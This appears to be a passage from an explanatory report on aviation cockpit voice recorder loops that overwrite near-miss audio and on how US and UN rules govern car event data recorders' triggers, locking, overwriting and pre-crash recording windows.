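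The first officer of the FedEx 767 was worried about the other aircraft, a 737, so he looked up from the instruments. He saw a light, then the outline of the 737, and called for the captain to abandon the landing. The throttles moved at 06:40:29. At their closest, the aircraft were 150 to 170 feet apart, less than the length of the 767.

Both cockpit recorders held two hours, so both would overwrite the near-collision at about 08:40. The FedEx aircraft landed at 07:05 and stood at Austin with its engines running until 08:23. Someone could have stopped its recorder during those 78 minutes. The crew knew about the near-collision, since the first officer had radioed the Southwest crew to abort their takeoff. But the aircraft left for Memphis with the recorder running and arrived at 10:07.

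The Southwest crew could not have saved the recording of the near-collision by pulling the circuit breaker on arrival. They reached Cancún at 08:47 Austin time, about six minutes after a loop of exactly two hours would have overwritten it.

The NTSB wanted to know when the FedEx first officer saw the 737 and how he told the captain to go around. He put the sighting at a height of about 150 feet, and the flight data recorder shows the missed approach beginning at 70 feet. The cockpit recording would have shown how much of the time in between was spent seeing the 737, calling for the go-around and reacting to the call. Without it, investigators could not time his call precisely, and that timing matters for judging how much warning a crew needs in fog.

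The investigators still had both flight data recorders, radio recordings, interviews, and aircraft position broadcasts picked up by private ground receivers. They determined from this evidence that the controller had wrongly assumed the 737 would be gone before the 767 arrived. Because the main error was in the control tower, the cockpit recordings mattered less in finding the cause than they would have in San Francisco.

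The controller said he had told departing crews that he expected them to be at the edge of the runway when they reported ready, but investigators found no evidence of this on the tower's radio recordings. Without the cockpit recording, they could not check the pilots' recollections of what they said to each other in the same way.

### Portland, January 2024

Alaska Airlines flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon, at about 17:07 on 5 January 2024. At 17:12:33, as it climbed through 14,830 feet, a panel filling an unused exit blew out of the fuselage. The loss of pressure threw open the cockpit door and blew off the first officer's headset. The pilots put on oxygen masks, descended and landed back at Portland at 17:26:46.

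The recording of the blowout would have survived only if someone had stopped the two-hour recorder by 19:12, an hour and three-quarters after landing. The airline's manual told crews to pull the circuit breakers of both flight recorders as soon as possible once the aircraft was secure, but nobody did. The audio investigators recovered begins at 18:31:29, more than an hour after the landing. Since the recorder holds at least two hours, it must still have been running at about 20:31.

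Investigators wanted the recording mainly to study how the crew communicated. The captain and a flight attendant repeatedly tried and failed to reach each other over the intercom while the pilots wore their masks. The NTSB could not determine whether anything besides the roar of air caused the problem. Knowing this could have helped identify a change in equipment, procedures or training.

The investigators did solve a related problem through interviews and a study of the equipment. When the pilots took off their masks, they heard a loud noise in their headsets because they had not pressed a switch that turned off the mask microphones. Both pilots had much more experience with an older 737 that had a different arrangement.

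The lost cockpit recording could have contributed little to the search for the mechanical cause, because the decisive mistake happened before the airline received the aircraft. The Los Angeles Times reported that a Portland teacher found the missing panel. Marks on the panel and the aircraft showed that four securing bolts had been missing. Investigators traced this to work at Boeing's factory, where staff had opened the panel without creating the record that should have prompted an inspection when they closed it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

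### Crashes stop the loop

All four crews landed safely with the electrical power still on, so their recorders could keep overwriting old audio. A major accident usually cuts the power, which stops the recorder. The cockpit recording is therefore more likely to be lost when the aircraft is still fit to fly than when it is destroyed.

When a UPS cargo jet crashed on takeoff from Louisville in November 2025, its cockpit recorder preserved two hours and four minutes of good-quality audio, according to AVweb's *NTSB Friday Updates on UPS MD-11 Crash*. After another cargo jet ran off a runway in Miami in September 2026, the NTSB (2026) successfully read out its cockpit recorder, an FA2100, the same model as on the Alaska aircraft.

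However, a crash preserves only what the recorder has captured. In January 2025, a medical transport Learjet crashed in Philadelphia, killing seven people. Investigators recovered its cockpit recorder from eight feet down in the impact crater, and specialists repaired it, but it had probably recorded no sound for several years, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

Because of this selection effect, investigators hear too little from crews who recovered, compared with crews who lost control of events. The FedEx first officer's call prevented a possible collision at Austin. Other pilots could learn from how he made it, but the cockpit recorder overwrote the evidence as the aircraft flew on.

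A missing recording usually does less harm after a near miss than after a fatal crash, because investigators can interview the crew. The NTSB determined a probable cause in all three cases without a recording. But interviews depend on what people remember and choose to disclose. After the 2023 runway incursion at Kennedy, the NTSB thought a recording might have revealed distractions or irrelevant conversations that the pilots had not reported.

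Pilots who do not realise how close they came to an accident have little reason to stop the recorder. Both Air Canada pilots told investigators that they had not seen the aircraft on the taxiway. Investigators needed to understand this lack of awareness, but it may also have delayed the report that could have saved the recording. If this is common, two-hour loops are especially likely to overwrite recordings of near misses in which the crew did not notice the danger.

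### Would 25 hours have been enough?

A 25-hour recorder would almost certainly have kept the cockpit recordings from Austin and Portland. The NTSB learned of the Austin incident the same day, and in Portland somebody stopped the recorder a little over three hours after the blowout. The Southwest aircraft's flight data recorder is nearly a direct test, because it held about 27 hours and still contained the whole incident flight.

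It is less certain that a 25-hour loop would have kept the San Francisco approach, because the NTSB didn't hear of the incident until 46 hours later. The outcome depends on how long the aircraft was powered on during that time. At ten hours a day, the recorder would have run for about 19 hours and kept the approach, but at 14 hours a day it would have run for nearly 27 and overwritten it. Air Canada could have removed the doubt by stopping the recorder when the pilots made their report, since the aircraft had made only one more flight by then and the approach would still have been well within the loop.

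After an aircraft lost pitch control on takeoff from Austin in 2013, investigators did not learn of the event for four days, and by then the cockpit recording had been overwritten. A 25-hour loop would have kept the recording only if the recorder had been powered for about six hours a day or less.

Three of the 14 cases in the 2024 letter, the runway incursions in San Diego, Boston and Sarasota, are marked "delayed notification", but the NTSB does not say how long the delays were. For some of the other cases, it does not know how long the recorder kept running. It is therefore impossible to count exactly how many recordings a 25-hour recorder would have saved. The recordings most likely to have been saved are those from the 11 cases without that note, provided that someone at the airline acted within the first day or so.

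Some events are discovered only when someone later reviews flight data, as FlightGlobal noted in its account of the board's 2018 recommendations. The board acknowledged learning of some events after more than 25 hours of operation, and called for "layers of protection" in addition to the longer loop.

Since the Portland accident, Alaska Airlines' dispatchers, flight operations staff and maintenance controllers have shared responsibility with the pilots for saving the recording. The NTSB thinks these procedures would probably have saved the Portland recording, even with a two-hour loop. They could also have saved the FedEx recording during the aircraft's 78 minutes on the ground. For the Southwest flight to Cancún, stopping the recorder after landing would have been too late, and only a longer loop would have helped.

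Two-hour recorders have continued to lose evidence. The latest cases on the board's list are a flight control malfunction over Côte d'Ivoire in January 2025 and a runway incursion in Chicago that February. In 2026 the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* still described overwriting as a risk to much of the operating fleet. Even a fairly new airliner can have a two-hour loop. The Alaska aircraft had made only 154 flights when it lost the panel, and its owner has until May 2030 to replace the recorder.

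## How a crash triggers and locks a car's event data recorder

A car's event data recorder (EDR) saves its data when a crash triggers it, so unlike a cockpit recorder, it does not depend on anyone to stop it. The record can still be missing if the collision is too mild to trigger a save or if a later bump replaces the data before anyone reads them.

Two sets of rules govern these recorders. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets requirements in Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations. These apply to any recorder that a carmaker fits to a car or other light vehicle, but they do not require carmakers to fit one. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5 percent of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a recorder that complies. UN Regulation No 160 has almost the same trigger but different rules on overwriting.

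### One frontal crash, step by step

The recorder is normally part of the air bag control module, a small computer that analyses signals from the crash sensors and fires the air bags. *Analysis of Event Data Recorder Data for Vehicle Safety Improvement* (daSilva, 2008) traces these devices to some 1974 General Motors (GM) models. The vehicle already processes most of the data, so saving them takes little extra hardware: a buffer in the module's working memory (RAM) with room for one record, a permanent memory chip, and one or more capacitors, which hold a small reserve of electrical energy.

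Suppose a car hits a wall at 50 km/h and slows at a steady 15 g (fifteen times the acceleration of gravity) until it stops. Deceleration in a real crash is uneven, but assuming a constant rate makes the times easy to calculate. The last two rows of the table use definitions from NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2008), which amended the American rule.

| Time after contact | What happens |
|---|---|
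| Before contact | New samples of speed, throttle and braking replace the oldest in the RAM buffer |
| 1.5 milliseconds | The car has lost 0.8 km/h, enough to set time zero |
| 15 milliseconds | The car has lost 8 km/h, which meets the trigger, so the recorder freezes the pre-crash data and continues to collect crash data |
| 94 milliseconds | The car has stopped |
| 113 milliseconds | The speed has changed by no more than 0.8 km/h in the last 20 milliseconds, which marks the end of the event |
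| 143 milliseconds | The required series of delta-V values is complete |

If the module fires an air bag before the car has lost 8 km/h, the deployment is the trigger instead.

The recorder copies the buffer to permanent memory only after the impact is over. By then the crash may have destroyed the battery or cut its cables. Designers therefore assume the main power is gone and use capacitors that store enough energy for the whole transfer. If an air bag has fired, the recorder also locks the record.

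Every timestamp in the record is measured from time zero, which lets an investigator line up the driver's braking, the air bag's firing and the change in speed, and compare one car's record with another's. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006) defines time zero in two ways, depending on the type of air bag module. Some modules "wake up" when the accelerometer passes a preset level, such as 2 g for one millisecond, and their time zero is the moment of waking. Others analyse the signal continuously, and their time zero is the start of a 20-millisecond interval in which the car's forward speed changes by more than 0.8 km/h, so the recorder can identify it only from data it has already captured.

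Cars that record sideways delta-V apply a similar test to it, with a threshold of 0.8 km/h in five milliseconds. An air bag deployment sets time zero if it comes before any of these. NHTSA expected the two kinds of module to agree closely in a major crash, where acceleration rises quickly. They may agree less well in a collision that builds up slowly.

Setting time zero does not save any data. A speed change of 0.8 km/h in 20 milliseconds takes an average acceleration of only 1.1 g, which a car may reach by hitting a kerb.

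### What meets the trigger

The recorder must save an event when the car's velocity changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when a non-reversible restraint, such as an air bag, deploys. To find the average acceleration that the first condition demands, convert the speed to metres per second and divide by the time:

8 km/h = 2.22 m/s

2.22 m/s ÷ 0.15 s = 14.8 m/s², or about 1.5 g

Hard braking on a dry road reaches about 1 g. In 150 milliseconds it takes off

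9.81 m/s² × 0.15 s = 1.47 m/s, or about 5.3 km/h

A car braking at 1 g from 100 km/h to a standstill loses at most 5.3 km/h in any 150 milliseconds, which is too little to trigger the recorder. Nothing is saved, even if the car nearly hit something. Without the time limit, every stop at a traffic light would trigger the recorder.

Delta-V depends on the masses of the vehicles as well as the speed at impact. Suppose a 2,400 kg SUV runs at 20 km/h into a stationary 1,200 kg car, and the two move on together. They share the SUV's momentum and end up at 13.3 km/h. The car has gained 13.3 km/h, which is enough for its recorder to save the event, but the SUV has lost only 6.7 km/h, which is too little for its recorder to do so. Investigators then have data from the stationary car but none from the SUV that hit it.

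Whether a crash triggers the recorder also depends on its direction. The UNECE rules apply the 8 km/h threshold separately to velocity changes along the car and across it, and also make the firing of pedestrian-protection systems a trigger. The American rule applies the threshold to sideways changes only in vehicles that record sideways delta-V. NHTSA acknowledged in 2006 that a side impact might not trigger the recorder in other vehicles. Under both sets of rules, a diagonal collision can also fail to trigger the recorder. If it changes the car's velocity by 7.5 km/h both lengthwise and sideways, the total change is 10.6 km/h, but neither component reaches 8 km/h. NHTSA's original proposal would have avoided this in vehicles that measure both components, because it used the combined change in the horizontal plane.

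The threshold is also imprecise. In 2008 NHTSA widened the permitted error in delta-V from 5 to 10 percent, after suppliers and carmakers showed that the accelerometers in ordinary air bag modules were no more accurate than that. With a ±10 percent error, a true change in velocity between about 7.3 and 8.9 km/h may or may not trigger the recorder.

The American rule at first had no separate trigger for air bags. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers pointed out that a shock to the vehicle could fire an air bag without causing the 8 km/h change in velocity that the rule required. Under a strict reading, the recorder would not have saved the event, even though investigators would want to know why the air bag fired. NHTSA agreed and made air bag deployment a separate trigger.

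### Why the threshold is 8 km/h

In 2004 NHTSA proposed a much more sensitive trigger, a change in speed of 0.8 km/h within 20 milliseconds. It took the figure from a recommended practice of SAE, the engineering society whose standards carmakers use. GM replied that such a trigger would cause too many recordings and could wear out the module's memory over the life of the vehicle. Hyundai, Kia and the parts maker Delphi expected potholes and kerbs to set it off. They argued that frequent rewriting might cause the memory to fail and leave no working recorder for a real crash.

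The two thresholds require similar average accelerations, 1.1 g and 1.5 g, but differ mainly in how long the acceleration has to last. A pothole that jolts the car at 5 g for ten milliseconds changes its velocity by about 1.8 km/h, which is more than twice the proposed threshold but less than a quarter of the final one. The jolt would have to average almost 23 g to reach 8 km/h in the same time.

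NHTSA disagreed that its proposed threshold would have overburdened the memory, because the recorder would have written a new event only if its delta-V was larger than that of the event already stored. After a few bumps, it would have ignored most others. But the agency adopted the higher threshold that GM, DaimlerChrysler, Ford and Toyota had requested, because it simplified the recorder's task and still caught most significant crashes. GM had also noted that this threshold was consistent with the federal bumper standard. NHTSA kept its original, lower threshold in the rule as the test for time zero.

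Other commenters wanted a less or more sensitive trigger. TRW Automotive, a supplier, suggested letting the air bag system determine the trigger. NHTSA refused because it wanted data from severe crashes in which the air bags had not fired, and because carmakers' different deployment strategies would have given each model its own threshold. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, asked the agency to consider near misses in a future rule. NHTSA answered that near misses rarely produce a strong physical signal, so a trigger sensitive enough to catch them would create many files.

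NHTSA's 2004 proposal compared events by size so that a minor one, such as a tow truck loading the wrecked car, could not overwrite an important one. When it raised the threshold to 8 km/h, the agency decided this comparison was unnecessary because every recorded event would be large enough to be of interest.

The higher threshold should keep out most jolts from a tow truck, but a later bump of 9 km/h would still meet the trigger and could overwrite a 24 km/h collision that fired no air bag, even though the collision is more useful to an investigator. The four carmakers had suggested keeping a rule that compares the size of events without a deployment. That would have protected the larger crash, but it would also let a 15 km/h bump from three years ago prevent the recorder from saving a 12 km/h crash today.

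### Which records a new event can replace

The first version of the American rule, in 2006, required recorders to delete all earlier data before saving data from a new crash. The Alliance objected that this contradicted the requirement to lock air bag records. Deletion also took processing time, which the recorder might need for a second deployment soon after the first. In 2008 NHTSA allowed recorders to overwrite old data directly. The table compares the American provisions in force in January 2025, as reprinted in FindLaw's *Data capture*, with the 2021 text of the UN regulation.

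| | Part 563 (United States) | Regulation 160 (United Nations) |
|---|---|---|
| Events to store | The air bag deployment, or up to two events if no air bag fires | Memory for at least three events |
| Locked records | Frontal air bag deployments, and side air bag deployments if the recorder stores sideways delta-V | Deployments of any non-reversible restraint or pedestrian-protection system, and some frontal impacts above 25 km/h |
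| Memory full, new event without a deployment | The maker may overwrite an earlier event that fired no air bag, or leave the new one unrecorded | The new event replaces the oldest unlocked one, unless the maker has chosen another order |
| Memory full, new deployment | The recorder must save it, but may not overwrite an earlier air bag record | The new event replaces any unlocked data |

The 25 km/h lock applies to cars that have no non-reversible restraint for frontal impacts. Without it, even a severe frontal crash would leave the record unlocked, because these cars have no such restraint to deploy. The 25 km/h change in speed must again occur within 150 milliseconds, which requires an average deceleration of about 4.7 g, three times what the trigger needs. The lock does not cover rear impacts, so if another vehicle hits the car from behind and no restraint fires, the record stays unlocked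 however large the delta-V.

The rules also differ on seat belt pretensioners, which pull the belt tight in a crash. If a 12 km/h collision fires a non-reversible pretensioner but no air bag, the recorder locks the data under the UN regulation. A later event can overwrite the data under Part 563, because the American lock depends only on air bags.

Section 563.9, the American provision for a full memory, gives carmakers a choice that can determine whether a crash record is kept. Suppose a car's memory holds records of two minor bumps from last year when the car has a 12 km/h collision that fires no air bag. Depending on the maker, the recorder may replace one of the old records with the new one, or keep both and discard the new one, and either method complies with the rule. Unlike the UN regulation, section 563.9 does not require makers to tell the authorities which method they use.

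An investigator who finds a stored event therefore has to check which collision it belongs to. The UN regulation does not require recorders to store the date and time of an event, but recorders under both sets of rules count how many times the driver has switched the car on and store that count with the event. If the count at download is several hundred higher, the data come from an old event, and the recorder may have saved nothing from the crash under investigation.

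A lock is meant to protect data from people as well as from later events. The Automotive Occupant Restraints Council, an industry group, asked NHTSA to let outside tools erase a locked record after download so that owners could reuse the module. NHTSA refused because this could encourage the development of tools for destroying evidence, and said it understood "locked" to rule out changes or deletion by external means. Services and tools for tampering with air bag control modules are nevertheless commercially available, according to *Light-Vehicle Event Data Recorder Technologies* (Gabler, Tsoi and colleagues, 2020).

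### Minor events that disappear

Before Part 563 took effect, some recorders deleted unlocked data even if no new event replaced it. According to daSilva, GM's recorders typically cleared an event without a deployment after 250 engine starts, or about 60 days of driving. If a passenger first complained of an injury three months after a minor collision, the recorder had probably already erased the data. Under section 563.9 and the UN regulation, by contrast, an unlocked event stays in permanent memory until another event replaces it.

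daSilva analysed 2,541 recorder files that NHTSA's investigators had downloaded between 2000 and 2005, about 97 percent of them from GM vehicles. About 65 percent of the files held a single event, while 774 held one deployment and one event without a deployment. The second group shows that early recorders could keep a minor event beside a major one. But the files cannot show how many minor events the recorders had already erased or overwritten, since only the survivors were left to count. NHTSA's tow truck is likewise an illustration of the danger and gives no measure of how often it happens.

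### Power that fails during the crash

A crash that triggers the recorder may also cut off its power before the data are saved. In 2006 NHTSA noted that severe crashes often interrupt or destroy a vehicle's electrical system, and that a small file was much more likely to survive than a large one. This was one reason it required delta-V and left acceleration optional. NHTSA counted about 26 values for a delta-V series and up to 76 for the acceleration data it had proposed.

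Smaller files also reduced the estimated cost. DaimlerChrysler, Ford and Toyota estimated that the 2004 proposal would cost $50 to $500 per vehicle, while NHTSA estimated 50 cents. NHTSA estimated that the reduced requirements would cost no more than $1.7 million in total for the 9.8 million vehicles a year that already had recorders, or about 17 cents each.

A recorder without backup power is more likely to lose all its pre-crash data in a severe crash. A 2007 Ford model could store more than 20 seconds of this data, four times what Part 563 then required, but kept it in the engine and transmission control module, which had no backup power. Ford told NHTSA that the design did not meet the rule's requirements for surviving a crash test. Ford later moved the recording to the restraint control module, which met the requirements but saved only five seconds.

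Part 563 requires a recorder's data to survive the frontal and side crash tests that vehicles already undergo, and to remain readable for ten days afterwards. If an impact cuts the power, the recorder must finish saving that event but need not be able to save another. The consumer group Public Citizen asked for tougher tests covering fire, immersion and faster crashes, but NHTSA refused. The agency said in 2008 that it had downloaded data from nearly 5,000 vehicles in its crash tests and investigations, although wrecks in tow yards have little shelter from the weather.

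Many records are lost after the recorder has saved them, so figures on failed downloads don't measure how often power loss destroys a record. daSilva cites an estimate that investigators retrieved data from about 60 percent of the vehicles their equipment supported. Some recorders no longer worked, but in other cases the crash had damaged the diagnostic socket or the investigators lacked the right cable. Of 3,459 downloads listed in the crash databases, daSilva excluded 918, or about 27 percent. Some files were empty, perhaps because the reading had failed, while others carried the wrong vehicle identification number or had gone missing after the download.

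The impact can also damage the recorder. In survival tests that Gabler and colleagues report, a sideways load peaking at 4,900 pounds (about 2.2 tonnes) cracked the circuit board of a Ford Focus module. Another Focus module had a broken connector, which hindered the first attempt to download its data.

### Crashes with several impacts

A car may hit a barrier, spin and then hit a tree. NHTSA first proposed that recorders save up to three impacts in such a crash. Carmakers objected to the cost and complexity, and GM warned that the extra processing could interfere with the module's main function of deploying the restraints. The agency reduced the number to two after studying crash data from 2002 and 2003.

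In those years about 3.2 million light vehicles annually needed towing after a crash, and 850,000 of them had been in more than one impact. NHTSA estimated that 587,000 vehicles had at least two impacts above the trigger threshold and that only 6,000 had three or more. A recorder that can store two impacts would therefore be enough for about 99 percent of the vehicles with more than one recordable impact. The estimate is rough because NHTSA had a delta-V for every impact for only about a fifth of the 850,000 vehicles and assumed that the rest had crashes of similar severity.

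The recorder must save two impacts unless an air bag fires, in which case it has to save only the deployment. NHTSA made this exception to avoid burdening the processor while it was determining whether to fire the air bags. The agency estimated that, with the exception, recorders would have to save two impacts in about 340,000 vehicles a year. In the other 247,000 or so, the rule allows one of the impacts to go without its own record.

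If a car hits a barrier and then a tree, and the second impact deploys the air bags, the recorder may keep the data from the tree impact and discard the data from the barrier impact that began the accident. If the impacts are close together, the barrier impact may still appear as a sudden drop in speed, because the deployment record includes the five seconds before time zero (due to rise to 20). But speed is sampled only twice a second, which is too slow to show the shape of the first crash pulse.

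If the order is reversed, the recorder can lose the more violent impact. When hitting the barrier fires the air bags, the recorder may lock that record and save nothing from the impact with the tree, even if the second impact causes the injuries. Some early recorders exceeded this minimum, and 66 of the files that daSilva analysed held two deployment-level events.

The rule has to define when an event ends because a second impact may begin while the recorder is still collecting data on the first. The Automotive Occupant Restraints Council feared that the speed changes from a series of potholes could add up to 8 km/h and look like a crash. Toyota raised the case of a crash in which the change in speed hovers around 0.8 km/h, the threshold for ending an event, and asked for 30 milliseconds for the recorder to check whether the event was over. In 2008 NHTSA let an event end either at that threshold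 or when the module's own crash detection resets, so the boundary between two impacts depends partly on each maker's software.

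## How many seconds before a crash the recorder must hold

American rules have so far required a car's event data recorder (EDR) to save five seconds of driving data from before a crash. This pre-trigger window will rise to 20 seconds. NHTSA relied on measurements of how long drivers' actions last, whereas aviation regulators chose 25 hours mainly because of long flights and late reports.

### From eight seconds to five

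In 2004 NHTSA proposed that recorders keep eight seconds of pre-crash data on speed, throttle and braking. GM, Ford, DaimlerChrysler and Toyota replied that the proposal as a whole would need five to ten times the memory of existing recorders, and probably a better processor. Ford, DaimlerChrysler and Toyota asked for five seconds, and GM for about half that. In their experience, the extra time did not help people who reconstruct accidents.

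NHTSA settled on five seconds in 2006. It said in the Federal Register (2006), the US government's journal of rules, that the change would reduce the data written to memory and the processor's workload without much loss of quality "for our purposes". One of its main purposes then was to judge how well air bags and other safety equipment had worked, which depends more on the impact than on what the driver did beforehand.

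The agency cited no measurement of how often five seconds before the crash would be enough. For the crash itself, it required 250 milliseconds of delta-V data because research showed that this would capture the maximum delta-V 95 percent of the time, while 150 milliseconds would be too short.

In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to study how long a recording investigators need to find the cause of a crash, and then to write a rule based on the findings.

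### What five-second records missed

In *Event Data Recorder Duration Study* (2022), a Virginia Tech study for NHTSA, Chen, Tatem and Gabler examined rear-end, intersection and road-departure crashes, which make up about 70 percent of passenger-vehicle crashes. In the first phase, they used recorder files from a federal crash database covering 2000 to 2015. Of 10,895 downloads, they kept 1,583 that held pre-crash data from a single-impact crash of one of these types, with either an air bag deployment or a delta-V of at least 8 km/h. They weighted each case to represent crashes nationwide, but left out 33 cases because their weights made up over 30 percent of the total.

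If a record already showed braking or steering when it began, five seconds before impact, it missed the start of that action. The table gives the weighted share of records that missed the start of each action and the number of vehicles used to calculate each share.

| Action | Rear-end | Intersection | Road departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 35% (305 vehicles) | 35% (801) | 35% (404) |
| Steering | 80% (44) | 64% (109) | 88% (50) |
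| Releasing the accelerator | 9% (131) | 4–5% (283) | 8% (136) |

The steering figures in NHTSA's 2024 rule count any steering angle other than zero, so a driver following a bend counts the same as one swerving to avoid a crash. NHTSA nevertheless presents them as cases where the recorder missed the start of evasive steering. The figures also err in the other direction because, as SAE pointed out, some older recorders registered steering only beyond 16 degrees, so smaller movements appeared as zero. All three steering figures together come from just 203 vehicles.

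The braking figures come from a much larger sample, but 35 percent is an upper estimate. Most recorders sampled only once or twice a second, so the researchers assumed that each action began one sample earlier than the record showed. If a recorder that sampled once a second first showed braking four seconds before impact, they counted the start as missed. They also counted the first press of the pedal as the start of braking, even if the driver then released it. In about three-quarters of the rear-end crashes, the brake was on for a total of 2.5 seconds or less, so some drivers who pressed the pedal early must have released it at some point before impact.

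Chen and colleagues also describe the 35 percent inconsistently, in some places as a share of all vehicles with braking data and in others as a share of drivers who braked. In 68 of the 305 rear-end crashes, the driver never braked, so the two shares would differ. The paper also gives a figure of up to 56 percent, from a second crash database that supplied only 11 usable rear-end records.

The researchers could have tested an eight-second window directly. Of the 1,510 records with braking data, 915 came from GM recorders that could store up to eight seconds, but the researchers shortened these to five seconds to match the others. SAE objected that the full records could have shown whether the extra time changes a reconstruction. NHTSA replied that shortening them made the data consistent, which is true but doesn't answer SAE's question.

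Reconstructions of the vehicles' paths gave more support to a five-second window. Only 13 percent of 429 vehicles in intersection crashes had entered the intersection more than five seconds before impact. Nearly all of 212 vehicles that ran off the road hit something within five seconds of leaving it, and half did so within about 1.2 seconds. A five-second record therefore usually includes the car entering the intersection or leaving the road, but it may miss an earlier mistake, such as failing to slow for a red light.

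### How long drivers' actions last

Because the researchers used only the last five seconds of each crash record, the first phase could not show how much longer the window should be. For the second phase, they used two naturalistic driving studies, which record people's everyday trips with cameras, radar and other sensors. One followed about 100 cars for roughly a year each. The other, SHRP-2, covered 3,362 vehicles and nearly 50 million miles.

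The main results come from the 100-car study. The 90th percentile is the duration that nine in ten events do not exceed.

| Crash type | What the researchers timed | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | From braking to the closest approach to a stopped vehicle ahead | 4.5 s | 12.3 s |
| Intersection | From starting to slow down to leaving the intersection | 12.6–15.1 s | 16.0–18.6 s |
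| Road departure | From starting to drift out of the lane to returning to it | 3.2 s | 6.0 s |

Since a car's window needs to cover little more than the lead-up, L, a 90th-percentile rule picks the shortest window, W, for which

P(L ≤ W) ≥ 0.9

A single window for all three crash types must hold at least 18.6 seconds, the time needed for an intersection seven lanes wide. The researchers suggested 20 seconds, and NHTSA adopted that figure. The agency acknowledges that 12.3 seconds would be enough if intersections were excluded.

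Intersections take longest because the driver first slows down and then crosses. Slowing down alone took a median of 10.2 seconds. The result also depends on which drivers the researchers included. The driver came to a complete stop in 77 percent of the 11,682 intersection events they timed. The 90th percentile was 18 seconds for drivers who stopped at a signal and then went straight across five lanes, and 11 seconds for those who slowed only to between 10 and 20 mph. The researchers left out another 26,990 crossings in which the driver never slowed to 20 mph, because there was no action to time. Someone who runs a red light at speed is more like these drivers than like those who stopped.

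However, the times evidently exclude waiting at a red light, since the median crossing took less than five seconds even at the widest intersections. If a driver waits for 30 seconds and then pulls out in front of another car, a 20-second record contains the end of the wait but none of the approach to the intersection.

Under a 90th-percentile rule, the recorder will overwrite the start of the longest tenth of events. Investigators still get the last seconds before the crash, but may lose the part that explains how it began. A slightly longer window can greatly reduce this loss. At seven-lane intersections, 15 seconds would cover about half the events and 20 seconds about 95 percent.

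The result depended even more on what the researchers timed. If they had measured how long drivers kept a foot on the brake behind a stopped vehicle, the 90th percentile would have been 49.1 seconds instead of 12.3, because drivers often hold the brake while stopped in traffic. Using approaches to moving vehicles would have given 5.4 seconds. The choice of stopped vehicles was sensible because, although moving vehicles accounted for 84 percent of the 868,151 braking events, earlier research on the same cars had found that more than 81 percent of rear-end crashes involved a stopped one.

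The larger weakness is that these figures come from ordinary driving, in which almost nobody crashed. SHRP-2 data on 111 rear-end crashes provide a partial check. In the 90 crashes with usable braking data, the 90th percentile for the start of the final braking was 9.6 seconds before the crash. In the 64 with usable accelerator data, the 90th percentile for the final release of the accelerator was 11.8 seconds. Both figures support a window of about 12 seconds for rear-end crashes. About 82 percent of drivers began their final braking within the last five seconds, so a five-second recorder would have missed the start in about 18 percent of cases, roughly half the share in the first phase. In all nine crashes with steering data, evasive steering began within the last five seconds. The sample is tiny and the researchers counted only very fast movements of the wheel, but the result suggests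 that the first phase's 80 percent was largely ordinary steering.

The six-second figure for road departures is the least certain. The researchers looked for the start of a drift only in the five seconds before the car crossed the lane line, so they could not detect a longer one. In 14 actual road-departure crashes, the median driver last released the accelerator 23 seconds before leaving the road. Even a 20-second recorder would have missed that action in at least half of them. But 14 crashes are too few to set a recording window, and an action that early may have had nothing to do with the crash.

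NHTSA's report to Congress, *Results of Event Data Recorders Pre-Crash Duration Study* (2022), adds that the study did not consider bad weather, road conditions or higher speed limits. It also warns that the recording window may need to be reconsidered as cars take over more of the driving.

### Ten samples a second

NHTSA also raised the sampling rate. The old rule required two samples a second (2 Hz) for five seconds, or ten samples of each data element. The new one requires ten a second (10 Hz) for 20 seconds, or 200 samples. The change applies to speed, throttle and braking, which every recorder covered by the rule must store, and to engine speed, steering, anti-lock braking and stability control where the recorder stores them. A faster rate shortens the window that a given amount of memory can hold. Space for ten samples holds five seconds at 2 Hz but only one second at 10 Hz.

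The duration study did not test sampling rates, so the case for 10 Hz rests on reasoning and on the fact that some makers already sampled at 5 or 10 Hz. At 2 Hz, a tap on the brake or a quick steering reversal can fall between two samples. A car at 100 km/h travels almost 14 metres between samples at that rate, compared with less than three metres at 10 Hz.

Finer sampling can also help investigators identify pedal misapplication, in which a driver presses the accelerator by mistake for the brake. If a car surges into a wall, a 2 Hz record may show light braking in one sample and full throttle in the next, leaving it unclear whether the driver switched pedals or pressed both at once. With five times as many samples, investigators have a better chance of seeing the order of the pedal presses. Some uncertainty remains because recorders do not sample both pedals at exactly the same moment.

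SAE and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, criticised the duration study because it used older recorders that could not register several brake presses within one second. NHTSA replied that this was a reason to sample faster. The Collision Safety Institute, a consultancy, saw no need for a longer window but was open to a faster sampling rate if carmakers had more time to introduce it.

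### Objections and the delay to 2031

GM, whose latest recorders kept eight seconds of data before a crash, said this was more than enough to understand one. SAE expected the additional seconds to show little except a car driving steadily. Critics also noted that most of the cars in the study lacked modern safety systems, which might intervene within the last five seconds. NHTSA answered that anti-lock brakes in the newer cars had activated two to nine seconds before the crash. That range comes from four events, and the researchers measured the times back from the moment the car left the road.

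The industry's practical objections concerned memory, processors and backup energy. NHTSA had expected most makers to need only software changes and to use spare memory in the air bag module, but makers and suppliers replied that some recorders would need new hardware. A longer record takes longer to copy to permanent memory after a crash, so the capacitors that supply backup power may have to be larger. The suppliers' association MEMA said larger capacitors could require changes to the circuit board, its housing and the space for it in the car, and perhaps new crash tests. In 2024 NHTSA accepted that some recorders might need significant changes, but found that many newer ones already had enough memory, processing power and reserve energy. Nissan said some of its modules could record for 20 seconds without new hardware.

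NHTSA had proposed a lead time of about a year, while many in the industry wanted three or four. MEMA described three successive 18-month stages, or four and a half years in total. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that some makers might switch off their recorders, which the American rule allows. In December 2024 NHTSA set the deadline at September 2027 and rejected a gradual phase-in.

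The Alliance, SAE and Fiat Chrysler petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, again citing memory and capacitors. In May 2026 the agency kept the requirement of 20 seconds at 10 Hz but agreed to phase it in.

| Date of manufacture | Share of a maker's EDR-equipped vehicles that must comply |
|---|---|
| September 2028 to August 2029 | 25% |
| September 2029 to August 2030 | 50% |
| September 2030 to August 2031 | 75% |
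| From September 2031 | 100% |

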